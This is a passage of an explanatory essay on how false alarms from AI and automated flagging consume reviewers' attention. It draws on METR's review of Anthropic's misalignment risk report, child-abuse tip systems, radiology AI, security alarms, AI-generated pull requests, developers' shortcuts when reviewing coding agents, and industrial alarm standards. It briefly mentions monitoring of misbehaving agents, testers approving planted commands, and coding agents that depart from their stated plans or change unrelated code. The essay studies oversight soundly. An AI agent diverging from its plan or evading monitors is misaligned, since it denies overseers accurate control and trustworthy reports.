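Outsiders have had only limited opportunities to check any of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review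 but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

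This judgement was about whether the system would catch a misbehaving agent, and it doesn't show whether false alarms were wasting the reviewers' time. The two questions will probably become harder to separate. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, Anthropic will depend more on its monitors and on the people who read the flagged cases as the models become more capable.

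## Surveys and testimony from reviewers

Records can show how many flags reviewers received and how long they spent on them, but rarely which checks they skipped or why. Finding that out requires asking the reviewers.

### Tips about child abuse

In February 2026, The Guardian reported that US child abuse investigators had complained about tips from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The investigators, some of them testifying under oath in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company, said that Meta's automated moderation sent thousands of unusable tips a month and slowed down real cases. By their account, the tips took time away from the search for children in danger.

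Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a remark to a reporter, but this testimony was given in a dispute with Meta. The number of bad tips also means little without the number of good ones. If investigators receive 5,000 unusable tips a month and 500 that lead to abusers, they might well want to keep receiving them all, but if only five lead to abusers, most of the effort spent reviewing the tips is probably wasted.

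US law gives platforms good reason to report too much. A platform that becomes aware of child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, a national system run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The REPORT Act of May 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. It also raised the maximum fine for a large platform's first knowing failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000. There is no fine for a useless report, so the Act made misses more expensive for platforms and left false alarms almost free. Under the threshold rule, that favours a lower threshold for reporting, which leaves the police to handle the extra false alarms.

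The wider duty may matter more than the fine. Software can recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list. Deciding whether an adult's messages to a teenager amount to enticement takes judgement, so an automated system will probably make more mistakes. The fine applies only to knowing and wilful failures, so a platform doesn't risk it merely because its software missed something. It is therefore uncertain how far the Act lowered Meta's thresholds. Bad publicity and lawsuits also encourage lower thresholds.

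Meta faced that pressure in New Mexico's own case. In March 2026, a jury found the company liable for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million, the maximum, Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general then also sought a court order against Meta. Trial documents included an estimate by Meta employees that encrypting Messenger by default would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of abuse material. Meta thus faced complaints in the same litigation about sending useless tips and about giving up the ability to send others, though the verdict didn't settle how many of its tips were useful.

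### Telling urgent tips from the rest

Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* had already examined the whole system, drawing on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement and civil society. It is less one-sided than the testimony because it includes people who send tips as well as those who receive them. It describes officers overwhelmed by the number of reports, but concludes that the main problem is working out which ones to investigate first. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded a single illegal image, and an officer could not tell from reading them that one will lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader is still abusing.

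A made-up example shows why cutting the number of tips may not help. Suppose police receive 1,000 tips, 20 of which involve ongoing abuse, and can investigate 100. If the tips all look alike, police will find two of the 20 cases on average. If the platform sends only half the tips, chosen at random, ten urgent cases remain among 500 and police still find two on average. They find four only if the 500 tips removed are ones that would have led nowhere, and the platform needs some information to tell those apart from the rest. In signal detection terms, police need a higher d′, which moving the threshold can't provide.

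Some of the missing information would be easy to supply. Officers can do more with a report that gives the uploader's internet address, the time of the incident and the file itself, but some companies won't have engineers work on filling in those fields properly. NCMEC hesitates to give platforms written advice because a federal appeals court has treated it as part of the government, so telling companies what to look for could turn their voluntary searches into illegal government searches.

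Automation can also create work for the police even when it is accurate. Another appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform viewed it first. If software reports a file because its hash matches a known image, and no employee views it, the platform saves a few seconds and spares the employee a distressing sight, but an investigator may have to apply for a warrant. Many such files are memes, widely shared out of outrage or as a joke. They are still illegal, so the platform has to report them, and the reporting form has a box for marking them as memes. When platforms leave the box blank, closing these reports takes the police an enormous amount of work, according to Stanford Internet Observatory.

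In Meta's defence, a tip can be correct and legally required even if it is useless to an investigator. Several interviewees also called the CyberTipline enormously valuable, and it does lead to rescues and arrests. Interviewees said that platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and that it was often gone before the police asked for it. The REPORT Act has since extended the period to a year, as the researchers had recommended.

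Newer totals are also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* reports that tips with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Many of those tips don't show how AI was involved, and several can concern the same victim.

### Radiologists' opinions of a tool with known error rates

Radiologists' opinions of the AI tool that flags bleeding in brain scans for the veterans' teleradiology programme are especially informative because they can be compared with measurements of the tool. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, June 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 65 radiologists who had used it. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed, for some of the survey's 15 statements.

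| Statement | All 65 | 23 neuroradiologists | 42 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| The extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% | 52.2% | 23.8% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% | 30.4% | 38.1% |
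| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% | 17.4% | 38.1% |
| I would recommend that we keep using it | 29.2% | 21.7% | 33.3% |

The radiologists were dissatisfied with the number of false alarms but more divided on whether the tool was worth having. At least 24 of the 65 agreed neither that the lost time outweighed the benefits nor that the service should keep the tool. With so few respondents, the true figure behind the 33.8 percent could be between about 24 and 46 percent.

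The radiologists' impressions of false alarms and reading time fit the measurements. About four in five of the tool's flags had been wrong, and average reading times had not fallen after its introduction. The radiologists were much less accurate about the tool's successes. Only 32.3 percent agreed that it correctly identifies most bleeds, although it had found about three-quarters of them. A false alarm makes a radiologist stop and look again, so she has more reason to remember it than a correct flag on a bleed she has already seen. Several respondents commented that the tool mostly found obvious bleeds. They may have been judging it by the difficult ones, which would make their low opinion more reasonable than the overall detection rate suggests.

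A third of the radiologists thought the lost reading time outweighed the benefits. The measured loss was small, but they could still be right if the benefits were even smaller. The reading times also didn't include all the extra work. A few respondents mentioned consultations prompted by false flags, and one wrote, "I frequently get consults." Colleagues would naturally take a doubtful brain scan to a neuroradiologist, which might explain why neuroradiologists complained more about lost time while reporting less doubt about their own decisions. The survey wasn't designed to test this explanation, and the difference between the groups is only modest evidence that they disagree at all.

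People are less likely to report their own lapses. Four of the 65 respondents said they tend to look less thoroughly at a scan the AI has labelled negative. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn against treating this 6.2 percent as a measure of complacency, because respondents may give the answer that makes them look professional. Only two said they trust the AI when it conflicts with their first impression, but the experiment on aneurysms found that a false mark could change trainees' judgements a great deal. A radiologist may sincerely believe she ignores the AI's opinion and still be influenced by it.

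### What "99 percent false positives" meant

Security analysts, who watch a company's computers for signs of an attack, report some of the worst-sounding figures for false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security operations centre workers and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms and two disagreed.

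The number in the title is an estimate that one lead analyst made in conversation: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." Other participants' estimates varied widely. One reported a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 in every 200, or one in four.

When the interviewers asked what a false positive was, they learned that most of the alarms were what one participant called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what it was looking for but the cause is legitimate. The 99 percent figure is therefore not an error rate. For example, a tool may correctly report every computer with an outdated, vulnerable version of Java, but a company that needs that version for its business has decided to accept the risk. Such an alarm is much like a correct tip about a meme, or a report to curl about a real bug that no attacker could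 use.

Other alarms were plain mistakes. One centre had a customer that apparently sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database, and attackers sometimes try to run it through a website. Every sale of the furniture set off an attack alarm, and the analysts couldn't switch off the rule behind it because a real attack might look the same.

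The two kinds of alarm take up the same attention but need different remedies. A better detector could learn to recognise furniture, but it can't identify the old software a company has chosen to keep unless someone supplies that information. At one centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic until they learned that a new security tool was causing it. Nobody had told them about the installation, although the networking team sat right next to them.

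Analysts also pass false alarms on to others. Many centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and one engineer said that most analysts are afraid not to alert the customer, so they raise a lot of alarms "to be on the safe side". Like a platform under the REPORT Act, they would get the blame for a miss, while someone else, here the customer, does the extra checking.

Only two of the 20 people surveyed used tools based on machine learning, so the study is mostly about fixed rules and its percentages may not apply to AI. To gain access and trust, Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, who forwarded the survey and helped arrange the interviews. But analysts may be careful about what they say in a study their boss has approved. An earlier study found that analysts did not consider false positives a major issue. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to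 if some analysts count benign triggers as false positives and others see them as a normal part of the job.

Analysts' explanations of their reasoning are weaker evidence of their skill than their decisions. In a test by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), 12 staff of a working security centre judged 83 percent of cases correctly on real alarms but could rarely give a proper justification. Interviewing them about how they recognise a false alarm would have produced a poor description of a fairly good skill. An automated rule based on their explanations could therefore perform worse than the analysts themselves.

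### Maintainers' estimates of AI slop

In October 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Maintainers review proposed changes to a project's code, called pull requests, before accepting or rejecting them. The survey's most quoted result, reported in the foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, is that an estimated 25 percent of incoming pull requests are low-quality AI slop. The estimate was 31 percent for projects with more than 50 contributors.

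Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that only 111 people supplied that estimate and that nobody counted the pull requests. If the 25 percent is a simple average of their answers, a project that receives ten pull requests a year influences it as much as one that receives ten thousand, so it would describe the typical respondent's project rather than the share of all pull requests. The foundation recruited people through its own newsletters and social media and those of partners, including the survey's sponsor, Red Hat. Maintainers angry about AI may have been especially keen to answer, while the most overloaded may not have had time.

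Maintainers of large projects reported the most pressure. Carter writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64 percent of them said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, and 69 percent said contributions had increased, compared with 59 percent of all maintainers. Reviewers increasingly see code that looks clean at first but lacks proper tests or doesn't fit the rest of the project.

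Burnout was a concern for 63 percent of these maintainers, and the quality of contributions was a concern for 60 percent. Headlines emphasized the order, but the difference is about seven people at most, even if all 234 respondents answered the question.

The contributors described themselves as careful. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and only about one in five said they never disclose their use of AI. Maintainers and contributors could both be telling the truth, because people who send slop are unlikely to subscribe to a foundation's newsletter and fill in its survey.

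Project records support that explanation. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, November 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop. The senders had disclosed their use of AI in only 14 percent of cases. The number of such pull requests rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, after curl's invented security reports had almost disappeared. Maintainers typically closed them within three days, but could have spent five minutes or five hours working on a request in that time.

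Most maintainers gave no reason when they closed or labelled a pull request. Those who did gave reasons ranging from code that wouldn't build to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated. Closing a request without explanation is a sensible way to save time, particularly if the sender would only reply with more generated text. But without reasons, neither the survey nor the labels can show how many sound contributions maintainers rejected on instinct. Vanderose counted what maintainers called slop, so maintainers who use the word too readily would inflate the counts from both the survey and the labels.

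About three in four maintainers use AI to vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic, while 26 percent of projects have no way of checking AI-assisted work. The survey didn't establish whether AI review saves more attention than its mistakes use up.

### How developers decide what to check

Interviews can reveal how people ration their attention, which a count of flags or a rating scale usually can't. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about their work with coding agents. Most used agents daily. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent at work. They talked about reviewing the result more than any other form of oversight, and they had found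 four ways to shorten the review.

| Shortcut | What it replaces | How an error could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Reading the code | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Reading the code | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Skim the code, or the agent's summary and reasons | Careful reading | The fault is small, or the summary is wrong |
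| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Checking independently | The developer wouldn't recognise the fault |

Part of the pressure to take shortcuts comes from wrong output. When a developer asks the agent to fix an error, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so she feels she has to review everything again after each attempted fix. The developers also found agents' code harder to follow than their own, and one spent a long time trying to understand it just to change a font size.

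Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could read in full, and some of them seem wise. One developer approves every line of code that other systems depend on, while another lets the agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody will use. Both focus their attention where a fault would do the most harm. Reviewing plans carefully also fits Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than individual commands, and a bad plan is easier to correct than a finished program.

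Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is harder to defend, because people then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Even with that review, the developer may have had little chance of spotting a subtle fault. Another developer gives the same task to two agents and feels more confident if they agree. Agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it appears if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

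The 17 developers interviewed were experienced and worked at well-funded companies, 12 of them at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to leave the agents unsupervised. The interviews show which shortcuts exist, but the sample is too small to show how common each one is, and the researchers did not check the developers' code for faults that the shortcuts had let through.

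### Dangers that nobody noticed

Reviewers can't report a danger they never noticed. Many of the testers who approved Anthropic's planted commands presumably took them for routine requests, and would have reported nothing unusual on a questionnaire at the end of the session. Interviews with tired investigators likewise can't reveal how many urgent tips they closed by mistake.

Sometimes a disaster reveals that people overlooked a real alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, in which intruders installed software that stole customers' card details. A newly installed detection tool raised an alarm, and Target's security centre in Bangalore passed it on to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malicious software automatically. Most security centres avoid such features because,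 after many false alarms, they don't trust the tools to act alone.

The case comes close to showing the full chain from false alarms to harm, since there was a real danger, a correct warning and a person who could have acted on it. However, it is not clear why the staff in Minneapolis ignored the warning. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest only that the staff might have been sceptical of the alarm, but they could also have been busy or have misunderstood it.

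A security centre can look for such mistakes before an attack succeeds. Just as a software project could recheck a sample of its rejected reports, the centre could have a sample of closed alarms rechecked, starting with the kinds its analysts say they close fastest.

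## Estimates of what false alarms cost

If an organisation could put a price on false alarms, it could weigh them against the dangers its AI advisor finds. Published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different losses. The wage cost is what an employer pays for the time spent checking. The opportunity cost is the good the reviewer would otherwise have done in that time. Lost trust does harm later, when the reviewer ignores a real alarm or responds to it slowly.

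Suppose a hospital's false alarms take up ten hours of nursing time at $50 an hour. The hospital can pay an extra nurse $500 to deal with them, so that patients lose no care, or it can leave them to the nurses on duty, which adds nothing to its wage bill but takes ten hours of care away from patients. Adding the $500 to the ten hours of lost care would count the same time twice.

A worker's wage is a reasonable guide to the opportunity cost of their time if the employer can easily hire more people, because the employer would then keep hiring until an extra hour of work was worth no more than the wage. Employers can rarely hire that easily for a night shift or a small team of experts. A volunteer on a free software project earns no wage, but an evening spent investigating a made-up flaw still has an opportunity cost.

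Estimates based on paid time can leave out the harm from lost trust, because a nurse who silences alerts at once spends almost no time on them. In the 10,000-case example, a reviewer who became more sceptical after many false alarms caught 13 dangers instead of 16. With 499 false alarms, that is about one extra missed danger for every 160. She would keep missing more dangers after the AI improved, until she learned to trust it again. But the drop in her trust was an assumption, and nobody seems to have published a price for lost trust based on measurements.

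### A $315 scan and a $128,000 review

Stenberg's October slides quote an estimate by Contrast Security, a company that sells software security products. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, including 1,000 of high severity. The company estimated that reviewing the findings at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

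These figures imply 1,780 hours of work at about $72 an hour, or most of a year for one engineer. The hourly rate is plausible, so the estimate depends mainly on the 30-minute figure and the assumption that someone reviews every finding. A team that reviewed only the high-severity findings would spend 500 hours and $36,000. Contrast Security may benefit commercially if raw AI scans look expensive.

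The $128,000 covers checking all the findings, and how many were wrong is not clear from the quotation, so the figure isn't the cost of false alarms. If a tenth of the findings were real, the company would have paid about $360 to confirm each real flaw, which could be good value. The figure doesn't measure opportunity cost either, because it would be the same whether the engineer would otherwise have spent the year stopping break-ins or reorganising old files. If the company couldn't find another engineer, it might never pay the $128,000, and the loss would be whatever security work its existing staff gave up.

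### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin avoided pricing errors in money in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, expresses false alarms in terms of real problems found:

Net benefit = pH − (1 − p)F × t/(1 − t)

As before, p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The new quantity, t, is the lowest risk at which a person would want to act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. For this doctor, t is 10 percent and the odds, t/(1 − t), are 1 to 9, so the harm of nine unnecessary biopsies equals the benefit of finding one cancer.

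In one example, 10 percent of men with a raised result on a blood test have dangerous cancer. A second test detects 40 percent of these cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other men. Out of 100 men, the second test finds four cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies, while doing a biopsy on everyone finds ten cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. If nine unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer, the second test has a net benefit of three cancers per 100 men, and doing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of zero. But a doctor who would do a biopsy at a 2 percent risk of cancer should skip the second test and do a biopsy on everyone, because that raises the net benefit from 3.8 to 8.2 cancers per 100 men.

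Analysts can also subtract a "test harm" for the trouble of running the test. If the doctor would put at most 50 men through a perfect test to find one cancer, the test harm is 1/50 per man, or two cancers per 100 men. The net benefit at the 10 percent threshold then falls from three cancers per 100 men to one. Analysts could use the same method to account for the time an AI advisor takes on every case, including those it gets right.

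### Net benefit when capacity runs out

The standard formula assumes that someone can act on every flag. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) provides formulas for the "realized net benefit", the benefit that remains when resources are limited. In one hypothetical example, a model recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are available. The limit reduces the model's benefit and changes the best way to allocate the beds. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the benefit, but each false alarm then carries a higher penalty. A security team makes a similar trade when it calls in colleagues from other work to check its most suspicious flags.

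The table shows how much a limit on the reviewer's time can matter in the 10,000-case example. It gives the net benefit, measured in dangers found, after subtracting the harm of false alarms. The middle column assumes that the reviewer has time for only 240 of the 517 flags from the lenient threshold and checks them in random order. It also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm whether or not she checks it, as when an alert interrupts a nurse.

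| Harm of a false alarm | Lenient, all flags checked | Lenient, only 240 checked | Strict, all flags checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/290 of a miss | 16.3 | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| 1/100 of a miss | 13.0 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| 1/40 of a miss | 5.5 | −4.1 | 12.0 |

With unlimited time, the lenient threshold is worth using in all three rows. With a limit of 240 checks, it loses more than half its benefit in the first row and is worse than having no AI advisor in the last. If unread flags did no harm, the limit would cut the benefit by 54 percent in every row but could not make it negative. The results therefore depend heavily on whether flags do harm before anyone opens them, which few studies report.

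In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) used data from Stanford Hospital to simulate how limits on doctors' time reduce a model's benefit. Their model predicted which patients were likely to die within 12 months, so that doctors could talk with them about the care they wanted. The hospital's general medicine service admitted about nine patients a day, and a palliative care nurse judged that 29 percent of a sample were suitable for such a conversation. If doctors had time for only one conversation a day, the model delivered just under half of its best possible benefit. If they had time for three a day, but some conversations were refused and some patients went home before theirs could take place, it delivered about two-thirds.

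The simulation probably understates the loss from false alarms. Jung and colleagues limited only the number of suitable patients doctors could see each day, so a wrongly flagged patient never took a suitable patient's place. They charged about $3,300 for each unnecessary conversation, but this covered only the wages for providing it and left out the opportunity cost. If a doctor has time for one conversation that day and the first patient on the list is a false alarm, the doctor sees nobody who needs the conversation.

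They also found a remedy that didn't require a better model. Following up missed patients after they left hospital, with a success rate of only 50 percent, produced more benefit than adding one more inpatient conversation a day, at every starting capacity. A crowded queue does less harm when cases can wait and staff have a second chance to deal with them.

The lowest-ranked flags may add little, as in the ranked queue for the 10,000-case example. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. In one set of records, flagging 10 of every 100 patients identified 52 percent of those who died within 30 days, or about one death for every two flags. Identifying 90 percent took 37 flags per 100 patients. The 27 additional flags identified about four more deaths, or one for every six or seven flags. A hospital with time to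 review only ten of every 100 patients would miss fewer than half of the deaths the longer list identifies, provided it reviewed the highest-risk patients first.

### Hours of care for each true alert

For the Epic sepsis model, staff had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. At an assumed five minutes per evaluation, finding each such patient would take 2 to 5.75 hours of staff time. Counting each patient once and removing the four-hour limit would reduce this to about 19 to 38 minutes.

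A true alert doesn't always save a life, since staff may already be treating the patient or may be unable to help. At $50 an hour, 5.75 hours of work costs less than $300, which seems cheap for a chance to save one. If one true alert in 50 prevented a death, each death prevented would take between 100 and 288 hours of nursing time.

The hospital can't work out from an NNE whether that is a good use of time, because it also needs to know what its nurses would have done instead. If 288 hours of ordinary care would have prevented two deaths from falls, late medicines or unnoticed deterioration, the alerts do more harm than good. The hospital also needs to know whether the other care was delayed or never happened, and whether five-minute interruptions cause mistakes in the work nurses resume afterwards.

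### When it pays to check

In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checks short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Lijo's instructions set each look-up at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours. Nine look-ups cover the whole brief, so a full check takes 27 minutes. If a share q of the briefs contain an error, leaving them unchecked loses an average of 600q minutes per brief. The two times are equal when q is 27/600, or 4.5 percent, so a full check saves time on average only above that error rate.

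Lijo chose the figures behind this break-even rate rather than measuring people at work. The rate also gives a minute of checking the same value as a minute of repairing an error. If the reviewer's time would do twice as much good elsewhere, the 27 minutes would count as 54 and the break-even rate would rise to 9 percent. An organisation short of reviewers should therefore tolerate more unchecked errors than it would if it counted only wages.

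The AI reviewer mostly followed the arithmetic in its instructions. When it was correctly told that 2 percent of briefs were wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four cases, and when the stated rate was 10 percent or higher, it always checked everything. When Lijo told it that 3 percent were wrong but the actual rate was 30 percent, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. Based on the times given in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

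Lijo's mathematical model suggests that trusting an AI too little wastes less time than trusting it too much. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, a person who thinks the AI is wrong a tenth as often as it really is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, while one who thinks it is wrong ten times as often as it really is loses about 7. But this applies to drafts, which a distrustful person checks for longer. A nurse who distrusts an alarm may not check at all, so lost trust can do far more harm there.

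Checks that find no errors can also have some value as evidence. Lijo estimates that a company would need to fully check about 67 briefs, and find no errors, to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 4.5 percent. At 27 minutes each, those checks would take about 30 hours, but they could justify leaving thousands of later briefs unchecked.

AI systems with similar error rates can need different amounts of checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cheapest combination of AI and human review that would meet a chosen standard of reliability. It tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of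 GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's.

Choosing Sonnet 5 would save 96 human reviews per 1,000 audits, but people would still review 296 audits to raise the number of correct ones by about 35, if the system only just reached the target. The real gain is probably somewhat larger, since a system needs some margin above the target to pass the statistical test. The result also depends on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be, and tired clinicians might have to review more cases to reach the same standard.

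### AI checks on food-aid payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the cost of human review across whole US states. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of at least 6 percent must pay part of the cost of SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, which could come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year for some of them. The paper compares ways to choose which applications staff should check again before paying. A statistical model can rank whole cases by risk, or a language model can flag particular discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip.

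Of the 27 jurisdictions that began at or above 6 percent, combining AI flags with risk scores brought 26 below that level. Risk scores alone brought 25 below it. AI flags alone brought 19 below it, because AI can't find income that an applicant never mentioned. In the typical jurisdiction where risk scores alone and the combination both worked, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much.

Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50 percent of the time. With those figures, flags would take less than a third as much time per corrected error even if they were no more likely than ordinary checks to point to a real error. In a real programme that Chohlas-Wood describes, experienced staff checked two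 kinds of income in under 5 minutes per case, compared with 20 in the simulation. The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood tried other review times.

The share of false alarms is a bigger uncertainty. The simulation assumes 80 percent of flags are real, far above most figures from hospitals and security teams. At $40 an hour, each corrected error then costs about $5 in review time. If only 20 percent of flags were real, it would cost about $21. The sensitivity tests vary how many errors the AI catches and how long each flag takes to check, but not the share of flags that are real. Varying the checking time partly makes up for this, because doubling it raises the cost per real error as much as halving the share of real flags.

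Measured time savings in another setting were smaller than those assumed in the simulation. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. The assistant shortened their reviews by 24 to 34 percent, whereas the simulation used a 50 percent difference in time between a flag and an ordinary check. Reviewers were also more accurate with the assistant, so the time saved didn't come simply from careless checking.

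The simulation includes the cost of the reviewer's time but not the applicant's. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that a wrong flag could delay a family's food aid or lead to burdensome requests for documents, neither of which the simulation measures. A state could therefore lower its error rate and spend less on wages while eligible people waited longer for food.

### A trial to measure opportunity cost

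None of these estimates measures harm to unflagged cases. Hospitals whose sepsis model runs without showing alerts could look for this harm by turning the alerts on ward by ward. Hospitals that already use the alerts could randomly assign wards to a low or a high alert threshold, choosing two thresholds already in use. The model would record every patient's score, and researchers would compare patients who never reached the low threshold and so triggered no alerts on either group of wards. If more of these patients came to harm on the low-threshold wards, the extra alerts about other patients would be the likely cause.

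The researchers could record late medicines, unanswered call bells, falls and unexpected transfers to intensive care. For studies of time saved by AI, Lijo recommends that independent auditors check both groups for errors without knowing which group they are auditing. The same precaution would help here. The trial should also measure how long staff spend on alerts, to show whether any extra harm came with a measurable loss of staff time.

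The trial would need to be large. If 5 percent of unflagged patients came to harm at the high threshold and 5.5 percent at the low one, each group would need about 31,000 unflagged patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the trial measured late medicines instead, with rates of 20 and 22 percent, each group would need about 6,500. The Swedish breast screening trial enrolled more than 100,000 women, so even the larger number is possible. Both numbers would be higher in practice because patients on the same ward share nurses. For the same reason, including many wards is better than including many patients on a few wards. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, an analysis that ignored this kind of grouping produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true answer only 88 percent of the time.

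The same trial would show what the extra alerts achieved. Patients whose scores fell between the two thresholds would trigger an alert on some wards but not on others, so researchers could compare treatment and survival between the two groups. They could then report how many additional harms to unflagged patients occurred for each death prevented, and the hospital could decide whether the extra alerts were worthwhile.

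To measure lost trust, the researchers could move half of the low-threshold wards to the high threshold after six months. Those wards would then receive the same kinds of alerts as wards that had used the high threshold from the start. If their nurses still responded more slowly, the earlier false alarms would probably be the reason, because both groups would now have the same workload.

A software company could run a similar trial with its coding agents by giving review teams different monitoring thresholds. Serious accidents would be too rare to count, so the company could plant the same small number of known, harmless faults in each team's work, where the monitor doesn't flag them, and see how many each team finds.

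## Whether oversight rules and plans budget for attention

Few organisations will run a trial like that before using an AI advisor. Without one, reviewers depend on whatever limits a law, an industry standard or their employer's own plan sets in advance. A document that budgets for attention would state how many items a reviewer can handle, cap the false-alarm rate, set out what happens when the queue overflows, and require someone to measure all of this. Some fields adopted such rules years before language models, and those rules are a useful comparison for the newer ones on AI.

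### Alarm limits in industrial plants

Control-room operators in refineries and chemical plants have the most detailed limits. The main documents are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a British engineering guide usually called EEMUA 191, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The international counterpart of ISA-18.2 is IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets for a single operator's console.

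| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as a day | under 5 or 10 | more than 20 |

A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five.

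The first target is based on how long an alarm takes to handle. On average, an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond, so a 12-hour shift has room for 72 alarms. The operator can start on another alarm while watching the plant recover. Without that overlap, 72 alarms would keep the operator busy 100 percent of the time, and by the waiting-time formula the backlog would grow without limit. The exact numbers are partly convention. Emerson, which makes control systems, reprints a typical set of limits under which action is needed only above three alarms in ten minutes, and the trade magazine Chemical Engineering notes that sites often set their own.

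These limits apply to all alarms, true or false. This probably protects attention better than limiting only false alarms, because a true alarm also takes ten minutes, and a computer can count alarms without anyone judging them. The standards deal with useless alarms mainly by defining an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. They also set targets for faulty alarms, such as those that switch on and off repeatedly.

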